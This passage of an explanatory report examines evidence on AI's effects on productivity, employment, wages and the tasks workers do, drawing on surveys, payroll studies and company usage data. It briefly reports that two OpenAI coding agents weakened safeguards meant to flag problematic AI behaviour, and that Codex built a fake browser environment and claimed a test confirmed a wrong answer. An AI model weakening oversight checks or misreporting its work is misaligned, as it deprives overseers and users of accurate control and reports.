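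Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Productivity in firms and countries

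Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report in *Firm Data on AI* that, as of early 2026, over 80% of firms had seen no effect of AI on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a point a year. That is close to the bottom of the OECD range and well below Anthropic's 1.8 points.

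Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found positive gains in labour productivity that varied between sectors, and that more than half of firms had already invested in AI. They surveyed 734 senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, according to their column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. The two surveys can both be right. For example, if one firm in ten gains 10% and the others gain nothing, the average gain is 1% even though nine firms in ten report no effect. But both surveys rely on executives' judgement, and METR's trial suggests that such judgements can be badly wrong.

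US productivity grew 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same as the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure because it uses an annual rate, which projects the quarter's growth of about 0.9% over a full year. That 3.6% happens to equal the average of 1.8% since 2019 plus Anthropic's 1.8 points.

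McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, with output up 2.0% and hours down 0.5%. The annual increase had been 4.1% a year earlier, so productivity growth slowed while AI was improving quickly. The figures count hours worked by a new method, which gives faster productivity growth than the old labour force survey did.

Neither country's figures show how much of the growth came from AI. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes that US productivity has grown consistently since the pandemic, and suggests that weak hiring may be holding it back. An AI effect of half a point a year could easily be hidden among such changes, but a sustained extra 1.8 points would be much harder to miss, and the past year's figures show no sign of it.

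### What each measure predicts

In an office with ten administrators like the one in the example month, AI would save about 325 hours a month, which is as much as two of them work. If the administrators spent that time on more of the same work, output per hour would rise by about 25%. AI could not fully replace any of the ten jobs, so a forecast based only on the number of jobs replaced would show no gain.

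Converting the share of jobs replaced into a productivity figure requires an extra assumption. If machines did 47% of jobs at no cost and the other workers carried on as before, output per worker would rise by 89%. If machines did 9% of jobs, it would rise by 10%. Both calculations leave out workers whom AI helps with part of a job, and neither gives a date. They also show no productivity gain until AI has replaced a job, so they do little to explain a year in which productivity rises and most people keep their jobs.

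Task lengths can also overstate AI's effect on productivity. The ten administrators might spend the 325 hours they save waiting for a manager's approval, or making charts that nobody asked for. To find out whether productivity rose, the office would have to measure what it produces as well as the hours it saves.

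## From completed tasks to jobs and wages

In the office described in the previous section, AI saves ten administrators about 325 hours a month, or 20% of their working time. The employer could cut two posts, keep all ten people and produce more, or hire extra staff if cheaper work brings in enough new business. AI completes the same share of tasks in all three cases, so this share can't determine the number of jobs.

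The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain this with a model of opposing effects. Automation displaces people from tasks, so a firm needs fewer workers to produce the same amount. It also lowers costs, which can raise demand for what the firm sells and for people to do the remaining tasks. Technology can create new tasks for people as well, which Acemoglu and Restrepo describe as reinstating labour.

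### When cheaper work creates more jobs

Suppose the ten administrators work for a company that sells administrative services. Suppose also that AI is free and cuts the labour needed for each unit of service by 20%, and that the company's price falls in line with its costs. Employment then depends on how much more customers buy at the lower price, which economists measure by the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

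If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price, employment changes by this factor:

0.8 × 0.8^(−ε) = 0.8^(1 − ε)

The first 0.8 is the labour needed per unit, and 0.8^(−ε) is the factor by which sales grow after the price falls to 80% of its old level.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment | Change in employment if labour is half of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −16% |
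| 1 | +25% | 0% | −11% |
| 2 | +56% | +25% | −1% |

The sales figures and the first employment column assume that labour is the company's only cost and that competition forces it to pass on the whole saving. Both employment columns also assume that wages, hours per worker and customers' incomes stay the same, and that no new tasks appear. The last column assumes that rent, equipment and other non-labour expenses make up half the company's costs, so a 20% saving in labour lowers the price by only 10%. Even with an elasticity of 2, the company would then need slightly fewer than ten administrators. If the company kept the saving as profit, its price and sales would stay the same and employment would fall by 20% at any elasticity.

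A forecaster could know exactly which tasks AI can do and how much time it saves, and still be wrong about whether employment will rise or fall. The answer depends partly on the elasticity of demand, which is how much more customers buy when prices fall. Neither a list of exposed jobs nor a success curve measures this.

New tasks could absorb some of the saved time. If the office finds 160 hours of new work a month, such as writing rules for using AI, it needs one more administrator than it otherwise would. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. Among chatbot users, about 17% had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers promoted it, compared with about 8% where employers did nothing to promote it. These percentages are shares of workers, not hours, so they don't show how much of the saved time the new tasks absorbed.

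New kinds of work may also pay better, because few people yet have the expertise they require. *What makes new work different from more work?*, a post from MIT's Stone Center, argues this from American history since the Second World War.

### Whether AI takes the expert tasks

The effect on wages also depends on which tasks remain. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automating an occupation's easier tasks raises its wages and reduces its employment, while automating the tasks that require the most training does the opposite.

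Their argument assumes that each worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, which raises employment and pushes down pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Fewer people can then do the job, and those people earn more.

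The distinction is between expert and inexpert tasks, which is different from the distinction between non-routine and routine ones. Bookkeeping and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. For bookkeepers, these were mostly the less expert part of the job, and problem-solving remained. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks included checking stock against specifications and computing prices, which took more training than the counting and shelving that remained. Autor and Thompson give these figures for the United States, with wages adjusted for inflation:

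| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−31%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

Two occupations could easily fit a theory by luck, and the spread of large warehouses probably created many of the inventory jobs. Autor and Thompson therefore tested 303 occupations. They compared each occupation's official task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared or been added. They rated a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a field such as engineering or plumbing. In occupations whose remaining tasks had become more expert, pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall, relative to the rest of the economy.

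Occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them, whatever happened to the expertise they required. A count of automated tasks therefore partly indicates what will happen to employment, but it misses the effect of changes in expertise, which can work in the opposite direction.

Tasks may also change because wages do, for example if employers simplify a job that has become expensive to fill. To reduce this problem, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This prediction, which uses only the old task lists, also matched the direction of changes in wages and employment.

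The explanation for falling employment is less certain. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity of demand above 1, so in their model bookkeepers become scarcer because fewer people qualify. They acknowledge that demand for bookkeeping may instead have been satisfied, as in the 0.5 row of the demand example. In that case, average pay could have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left.

An MIT economics lecture (2026) applies the theory to an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks. If the occupation loses its expert tasks, employment rises and wages stay level or fall, whereas if it loses its inexpert tasks, wages rise and employment stays level or falls. A report that AI can do 25% of an occupation's tasks is therefore consistent with either outcome.

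Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this problem, because long tasks don't always require expertise. A bookkeeper may need ten minutes to find an error that a novice would never find, while copying records into a database can take anyone all day. If AI takes over the administrator's letters and filing, she still has the conference to organize, and her job requires more expertise than before. Having AI handle the conference budget and hotel negotiations instead might save just as many hours but leave a job that more people can do.

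Appel and colleagues considered the effects of AI taking over the tasks people already bring to Claude. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, there would be more travel agents and technical writers, but they would earn less, while real estate managers would become fewer and better paid. However, the study measured skill by years of schooling, which can differ from expertise. For example, an electrician's wiring work requires little schooling by this measure, but few people could do it without training.

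### What effective AI coverage adds

Appel and colleagues' effective AI coverage partly combines the two approaches. Like exposure scores, it gives one figure for each occupation, but it also accounts for working time and AI's failures. Plain task coverage measures only the share of an occupation's listed tasks that people bring to Claude.

Data entry workers rank much higher on effective coverage than on plain coverage, because Claude does well at the one task that fills most of their day. Radiologists also move up. Claude can't do the hands-on or administrative parts of their job, but it has high success rates at interpreting images and writing reports on them, which take up the most time. Suppose a radiologist has 20 tasks, and these two fill 60% of the day. If only these two appear in the data and Claude succeeds at them 75% of the time, plain coverage is 10% (2 of 20 tasks) and effective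 coverage is 45% (75% of 60%).

Anthropic names teachers and software developers as occupations that look less affected on the new measure. Their plain coverage is high because people bring a large share of their tasks to Claude, but Claude may fail at some of those tasks, and the ones that take longest may not be among them. For teachers, AI can help with grading and advising students but can't run a classroom. For developers, failures probably matter more. If all of a developer's tasks appeared in the data and Claude succeeded at each 61% of the time, its average for software requests on Claude.ai, coverage would fall from 100% to 61%.

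The measure still doesn't show how much work AI takes from people in the occupation. Appel and colleagues point out that data entry clerks probably stop typing what Claude enters for them, but that a conversation with Claude about the subject of a lecture may not shorten the lecture. A patient who asks Claude to explain a scan may also add to radiologists' coverage without saving radiologists any time.

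### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to study employment up to June 2026. It follows a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and 6% across the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

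The headline figure of 19% combines these two changes. If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would be at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The 19% is easy to mistake for the fall itself, which was 11%. The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others. Base pay hardly changed. An employed administrator could therefore see little change at work, even if her employer has stopped recruiting trainees.

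Employment growth also varied with how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations by whether Claude does a task for the user (automation) or works on it with them (collaboration). Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, along with total use, in one statistical model. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of automation. Among workers in their forties and older, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaboration.

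Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate knows. Experienced workers also have knowledge from practice, which AI may make more useful. This would explain the difference between age groups, though they didn't measure what individual workers know.

### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

An occupation's exposure score doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard checked this by surveying workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the surveys to official Danish records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how chatbot users and non-users had fared before and after ChatGPT's release. They made the same comparison for workplaces.

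Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for this, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the average effect on users' earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

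Users did change occupation more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but too few switched to affect the average. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with AI, since people often change occupation to earn more.

Early-career jobs also declined in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their share of young workers more than other workplaces did. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated the largest effect their data allowed. If every workplace that encouraged chatbots had experienced an effect that large, it would account for less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of employment, or about 0.14 of the 0.6 percentage points.

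This is the strongest evidence against attributing the American gap to AI, because it shows that young workers in exposed occupations can lose ground for reasons unrelated to their own employer's use of AI. But the comparison has weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers didn't encourage it or provide tools or training, so the two groups of workplaces differed less in AI use than their labels imply. Firms may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it. And the records end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they can do now, while the American gap kept widening until at least mid-2026.

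### Missing white-collar jobs and slower wage growth

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report on American white-collar work by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report extends the growth in white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 to the present. If that growth had continued, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million.

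The "missing" jobs are ones that never appeared. White-collar employment has also fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to employers not hiring people in the first place, which agrees with the ADP data.

The gap of 1.5 million depends heavily on the assumed trend. It would disappear if white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but it has the same possible causes. On its website, the Burning Glass Institute describes the report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, as showing how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers, but the report also cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

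In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but a change of a few per cent in the entry-level share of advertisements falls well short of explaining 1.5 million jobs.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how firms are adjusting. Edlich and Slok, working at the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using Anthropic's data on actual AI use. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. They think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

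Their results give reason for doubt, because the decline was 24.3% for service workers and not significant for top earners, even though white-collar workers use AI more. Low-paid workers' wages may have slowed after 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding on base pay is another reason for doubt, though their records exclude bonuses and shares.

### Other explanations for the gap among young workers

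Interest rates are the most obvious alternative, because they rose sharply in 2022, just before the gap opened. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that higher rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed occupations. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. Their August 2026 paper tests this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other respects:

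| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All of these | −8.0 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains about half, and what remains is not clearly distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be having a hard time for reasons other than AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Statistics on occupations alone can't show which explanation is right.

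A general slump in hiring could produce a similar pattern, because it would affect young people looking for work more than older workers who already have jobs. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and a slump would reduce the number of workers in the age group where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap. However, they also found it in jobs that don't require a degree and, less reliably, among people aged 18 to 21.

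The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a return to normal. They also say the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. That sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, so applying the 19% to the whole country would probably overstate the gap.

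Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. Given these and the Danish results, entry-level hiring has probably weakened in exposed occupations, but it is unclear how much of the weakening AI caused.

### Whether either measure predicted the changes

Exposure scores predicted where young Americans' employment would fall, at least before adjusting for education. They were poor predictors of total employment, which still grew in the most exposed occupations. Frey and Osborne's older scores had a similar weakness, since employment in their high-risk occupations mostly grew more slowly rather than collapsing.

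When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested total AI use, the share of use that automates tasks, and collaborative use together, only the automation share had a clear negative relationship with young workers' employment. This suggests that measuring what people hand over to AI may predict hiring better than measuring what AI could help with.

These studies group workers by occupation, age, or use of AI, and none records how long individual tasks take. Appel and colleagues also do not compare effective AI coverage with later changes in employment.

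A rough comparison gives little support to the idea that occupations with short tasks lose jobs first. In Denmark, early-career employment fell in fields including software development and law. In the MIT study, computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average and legal tasks took 10, compared with about three for office support. AI also succeeded less often in both fields than in office support. But these averages cover whole job families. A trainee lawyer may spend the day on short searches and summaries while a partner spends weeks on a case, so task length could still help explain why employment fell for young workers but not for older ones.

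Brynjolfsson and colleagues' explanation, that AI replaces knowledge people can get from books, predicts the same difference between age groups. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare long tasks that follow written rules, such as preparing a complicated tax return, with short ones that depend on experience, such as calming an angry customer. Hiring should hold up longer for the tax work if task length matters most, and for the customer work if the type of knowledge matters most.

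A direct test would also need to compare dates. A researcher could estimate how many hours workers of each age spend on tasks of each length, then check whether hiring fell as AI became able to do tasks of those lengths. If AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, hiring should fall in occupations with short tasks years before it falls in those with long ones, whereas if the rate drops as gradually as in the MIT study, hiring should weaken in both at about the same time.

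## How the kinds of work people do change

Forecasts based on the length of tasks AI can do imply that much of the change in work will happen inside jobs. As AI completes longer tasks, people spend less time carrying out each step and more time setting goals, dividing up the work and checking results. Forecasts based on the share of jobs replaced imply instead that people will move between occupations, as machines take over some jobs and the people who held them have to find others.

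Altman gave an early version of this second forecast at an event in India in June 2023. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’*, reports that he considered AI bad at whole jobs but good at tasks. For a programmer, Altman said, this meant "you kind of manage a team of extremely, extremely junior developers", each able to do only a one-minute task at a time. He expected AI to progress to ten-minute and then hour-long tasks, while the programmer still decided what to build and how the parts fitted together. He said AI might eventually learn to do that too.

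Sam Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that people would work at a higher level of abstraction. He thought this would change the kinds of problems they could keep in mind, as well as help them work faster. He expected people to still program a lot in five or ten years, some of them perhaps entirely in ordinary language. Economist Writing Every Day's *Notes on ChatGPT from Sama with Lex* (2024) suggests that programmers might then need skills closer to those of a people manager.

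In 2023 Altman also said that some jobs would go away and that new, better ones would appear. This can happen while the work within jobs changes too, but counting jobs doesn't measure that change. For example, bookkeepers who switch from entering figures to checking an AI's figures are still counted as bookkeepers.

### An administrator's month as AI takes on longer tasks

The example of the administrator's month shows how far the shift could go. The table uses the invented hand-off and checking times from the section on productivity: two minutes for a five-minute task, one hour for a five-hour task and ten hours for the five-day task. It assumes that the AI always succeeds, and that she keeps the five-second tasks because they take longer to explain than to do.

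| Longest tasks she delegates | Hours doing tasks herself | Hours instructing and checking | Share of her working time spent instructing and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 110 | 20 | 15% |
| 5 hours | 50 | 32 | 39% |
| 5 days | 10 | 42 | 81% |

When AI can do only the five-minute tasks, she hands over 600 of them a month, or about 30 each working day, and her larger tasks stay the same. She tells the AI what a letter should say, reads the draft and sends it. This is close to Altman's picture of the programmer with very junior developers.

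Once AI can do five-hour tasks, she also hands over 12 larger pieces of work, such as preparing the papers for a board meeting. She has to write down things she used to know without thinking, such as which figures the directors always ask about. She also can't check the result at a glance, so she has to decide which parts to check closely.

Once the AI can do five-day tasks, it can organise the conference. She decides the conference's purpose and budget, approves the venue before anyone pays for it, and calms the speaker who wanted a better slot. Her job title is the same, but she spends only ten hours a month on the kind of work that used to fill all 160 of her working hours.

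The last row adds up to only 52 hours. To keep her busy for the other 108, her employer needs more conferences and board papers, or different work for her to do. The director who used to ask her for a conference could also ask the AI directly. People can move up to setting goals only if there is enough of that work and nobody else is already doing it. Otherwise, the changes within her job lead to her losing it, as in the job-count forecast.

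### Running several agents at once

Some people already work like the administrator in the later rows. Codex users can start several agents and return to each one when it needs a decision or a correction. Johnston and colleagues recorded the most agents each user ran at once during a week in June 2026. Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of users never ran more than one at a time, and most of the others reached only two. Among OpenAI's staff, 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once.

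A weekly peak makes running several agents at once look more common than it is, because two agents had to overlap for only 30 seconds to count. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours, so for most of the day that person had no agent working. The heaviest 1% of users had agents running for a total of about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three running around the clock.

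The order in which people make requests also resembles delegation. In a sample of individual users' sessions from May 2026, the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be for work that would take a person over an hour. Users seem to hand over a large piece of work and then ask for smaller changes, as a manager would with a report.

More people are also using "skills", which are saved instructions that an agent can reuse. The share of active Codex users who used one in a given week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% by 11 June. Some of these skills come with Codex, so the figure overstates how many people have written down their own procedures.

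### Work outside a person's own occupation

AI can also change who does a task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work the company's business staff did with Codex. A financial analyst who has an agent write a program to tidy her data might once have asked an engineer for help. The task has then moved from one occupation to another, though the analyst and the engineer still have the same jobs.

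The figure is a share of output tokens, the small units of text a model produces, not a share of working hours. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to produce one number for a budget, so coding can make up most of the output while taking up little of the analyst's week. Codex also began as a coding tool, and staff may use other software for much of their ordinary work. Even within Codex, documents and other office work were the largest category for finance and marketing staff.

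### What researchers delegate

OpenAI's research staff provide a test of Altman's expectation that people would keep doing the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every phase, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

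This supports Altman's prediction less strongly than it seems to, because the shares again count tokens. A 1,000-token plan might take a researcher as long to think through as a 99,000-token program, yet it would be only 1% of the output of the two together. Even an accurate measure of how much planning researchers delegate wouldn't show whether they now spend more of their own time planning.

The growth in monitoring fits the prediction less well. Watching a training run for problems is a form of checking, which people were predicted to keep doing, yet researchers increasingly hand it to agents. In OpenAI's later figures, it was also the work agents did most reliably without help. AI may therefore take over routine checks as well as routine production, leaving people the cases where it is hard to say what a good result looks like.

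Letting agents oversee other agents carries risks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### What checking involves

Checking an AI's work can be harder than it sounds. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes asking Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a fault. Codex first gave an impossible answer, a change made after the dates he had given, and then one or two others that were obviously wrong. Its next answer was plausible, and Codex reported that a test had confirmed it.

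Luu asked for a video of the fault. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but it seemed wrong to him, so he tried both versions by hand. He found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to make the fault appear. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu still considered the exercise a huge time saver.

This is one programmer's experience with a model from 2025, and newer models may do this less often. But it shows why checking doesn't always become easier as AI improves. Luu could reject the first answers at a glance, but he had to do part of the work himself to reject the convincing one. In 2024, Fridman raised the worry that people would check facts less as AI got better. Altman replied that users understand that models make things up and know to check anything critical. Luu did check, but an employee with 30 other results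 to approve that day might have accepted the video.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40%, according to EconoTimes. Nobody had to make that trade, so the answer is better evidence of how useful researchers find the agents than of how many colleagues they could do without.

### Evidence from ordinary firms

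OpenAI is an unusual workplace. Its staff have no limits on how much AI they use, know the models well, and are trained to work with them. OpenAI also sells Codex, and everyone who wrote the Codex study works for the company or was paid by it. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI isn't a typical organisation, and present it as a view of what may come later.

Employees at other companies get a much smaller share of their output from Codex than those at OpenAI, where almost every department had passed 90%. In firms where Johnston and colleagues knew employees' job titles, the average engineer who used ChatGPT or Codex got 26.8% of their output from Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average legal employee.

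The best test in ordinary workplaces found little change in what people do. In this field experiment, published by Dillon and colleagues in 2025 and summarised by Johnston and colleagues, workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. They saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was limited evidence that the number or mix of their tasks changed. The tool helped with short tasks and was not an agent that could take on a day's work, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when AI does longer tasks.

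A study by Sarkar, also in their summary, found that programmers who did use agents shifted away from activities such as typing code and towards delegation. Together, the two studies suggest that the kind of work changes when people can hand over whole tasks, and changes much less when AI only speeds up the steps. But programmers on an AI-assisted coding platform had chosen to work that way, and software is easier to delegate than most work.

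Usage of Claude's chat service shows no steady move towards delegation. Anthropic classed 41% of conversations as automation in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November. Augmentation fell from 55% to 47%, then rose to 52%. Some of the people who delegate most may have moved to agents such as Codex, which these figures don't cover.

Johnston and colleagues give a historical reason why ordinary firms may change slowly. When factories first adopted electricity, many replaced their central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else in place. The larger gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged the machines around many small motors. Offices can rearrange their work more cheaply than factories could, so their gains may come sooner. The comparison makes slow change plausible, but it doesn't establish that firms will change.

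### Whether the remaining work requires less skill

Anthropic's data suggest that AI will leave people with less demanding work, whereas Altman's prediction implies that they will move up to more demanding work. Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling each task in O*NET requires. The average was 13.2 years for all tasks, weighted by employment, and 14.4 for the tasks people bring to Claude. Removing those tasks would therefore lower the average for the rest. If they made up a quarter of all work, for example, the rest would average 12.8 years.

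That comparison alone doesn't show that any particular job would become less skilled. Claude might cover half of a lawyer's tasks and none of a cleaner's, which would raise the average for covered tasks even if the lawyer's remaining work was as difficult as before. Anthropic also estimated how the mix of tasks within jobs would change, and found that jobs would become less skilled on average. Technical writers, travel agents and teachers would be among those affected.

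Real estate managers are one of the few groups for which the tasks Claude covers require less schooling than the tasks it doesn't. A manager who no longer had to keep rent records, for instance, would spend more of the week on negotiations.

Anthropic calls the calculation an experiment and doesn't predict that deskilling will occur. The calculation removes every covered task completely, although people still do part of the work in about half of conversations. It also adds nothing in place of the lost tasks, holds the models' abilities fixed, and leaves out how employers might respond.

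When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, new tasks can keep the average schooling the job requires from falling. For example, a technical writer might spend 20 hours a week writing, which requires 16 years of schooling, and 20 hours formatting and filing, which requires 12, for an average of 14 years. If AI takes over the writing and nothing replaces it, the average falls to 12. If she instead spends those 20 hours planning articles and checking the AI's drafts, which also requires 16 years, the average stays at 14.

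Altman's prediction and Anthropic's estimate therefore differ mostly over whether directing AI takes as much skill as doing the work, and how much of that direction employers will want. Job advertisements suggest that the answer varies. Chen and colleagues, cited by Johnston and colleagues, found that employers advertised less and asked for fewer skills in jobs prone to automation. In jobs where people work with AI, both demand and the complexity of the skills rose.

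### How beginners learn when AI does the short tasks

Short tasks are also how many people learn a job. A trainee administrator writes routine letters long before she organises a conference, and from them she learns which requests are urgent and who has to approve what. If AI writes the letters, the office saves time now but may have nobody ready to run the conference in five years. A single employer has little reason to prevent this, because it could pay to train someone who then leaves for a competitor.

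Checking seems to depend on this kind of experience. When METR compared people grading bug fixes to its own code, the maintainers agreed with one another far more than outside contractors did, and took less than half as long. The contractors were also professionals but hadn't worked on that code. Luu likewise caught the false video because he knew enough to doubt it and test the program himself.

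Beginners may already be handing AI the work they would have learned from. In the firms with known job titles, writing code was an especially prominent part of early-career employees' Codex use. Weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, whatever its cause, also means some never get the chance to practise.

Johnston and colleagues, however, found that people at every level also used Codex to understand existing code, test changes and analyse data. There was no simple split between juniors using it to write code and seniors using it to manage. A beginner may learn more by spending an afternoon asking an agent to explain a program than by spending a week fixing spelling mistakes in it. OpenAI's business staff are doing technical work they may have no training for, but nobody has measured whether they are learning to program or only learning how to ask an agent for programs.

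Agents can also answer beginners' questions at any hour. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers probably got their answers faster. But a colleague can notice when someone is asking the wrong question, and a trainee who never goes to office hours misses that help.

None of this evidence measures what beginners can do without AI after a year or two in a job, which is what an employer would need to know. Meanwhile, keeping some practice need not take much time. If a trainee administrator wrote 100 of the month's 600 five-minute letters and messages herself, instead of spending two minutes delegating each one, she would spend five extra hours that month. The office could choose the ones that teach her something, such as replies to complaints, and leave the address labels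 to the AI.
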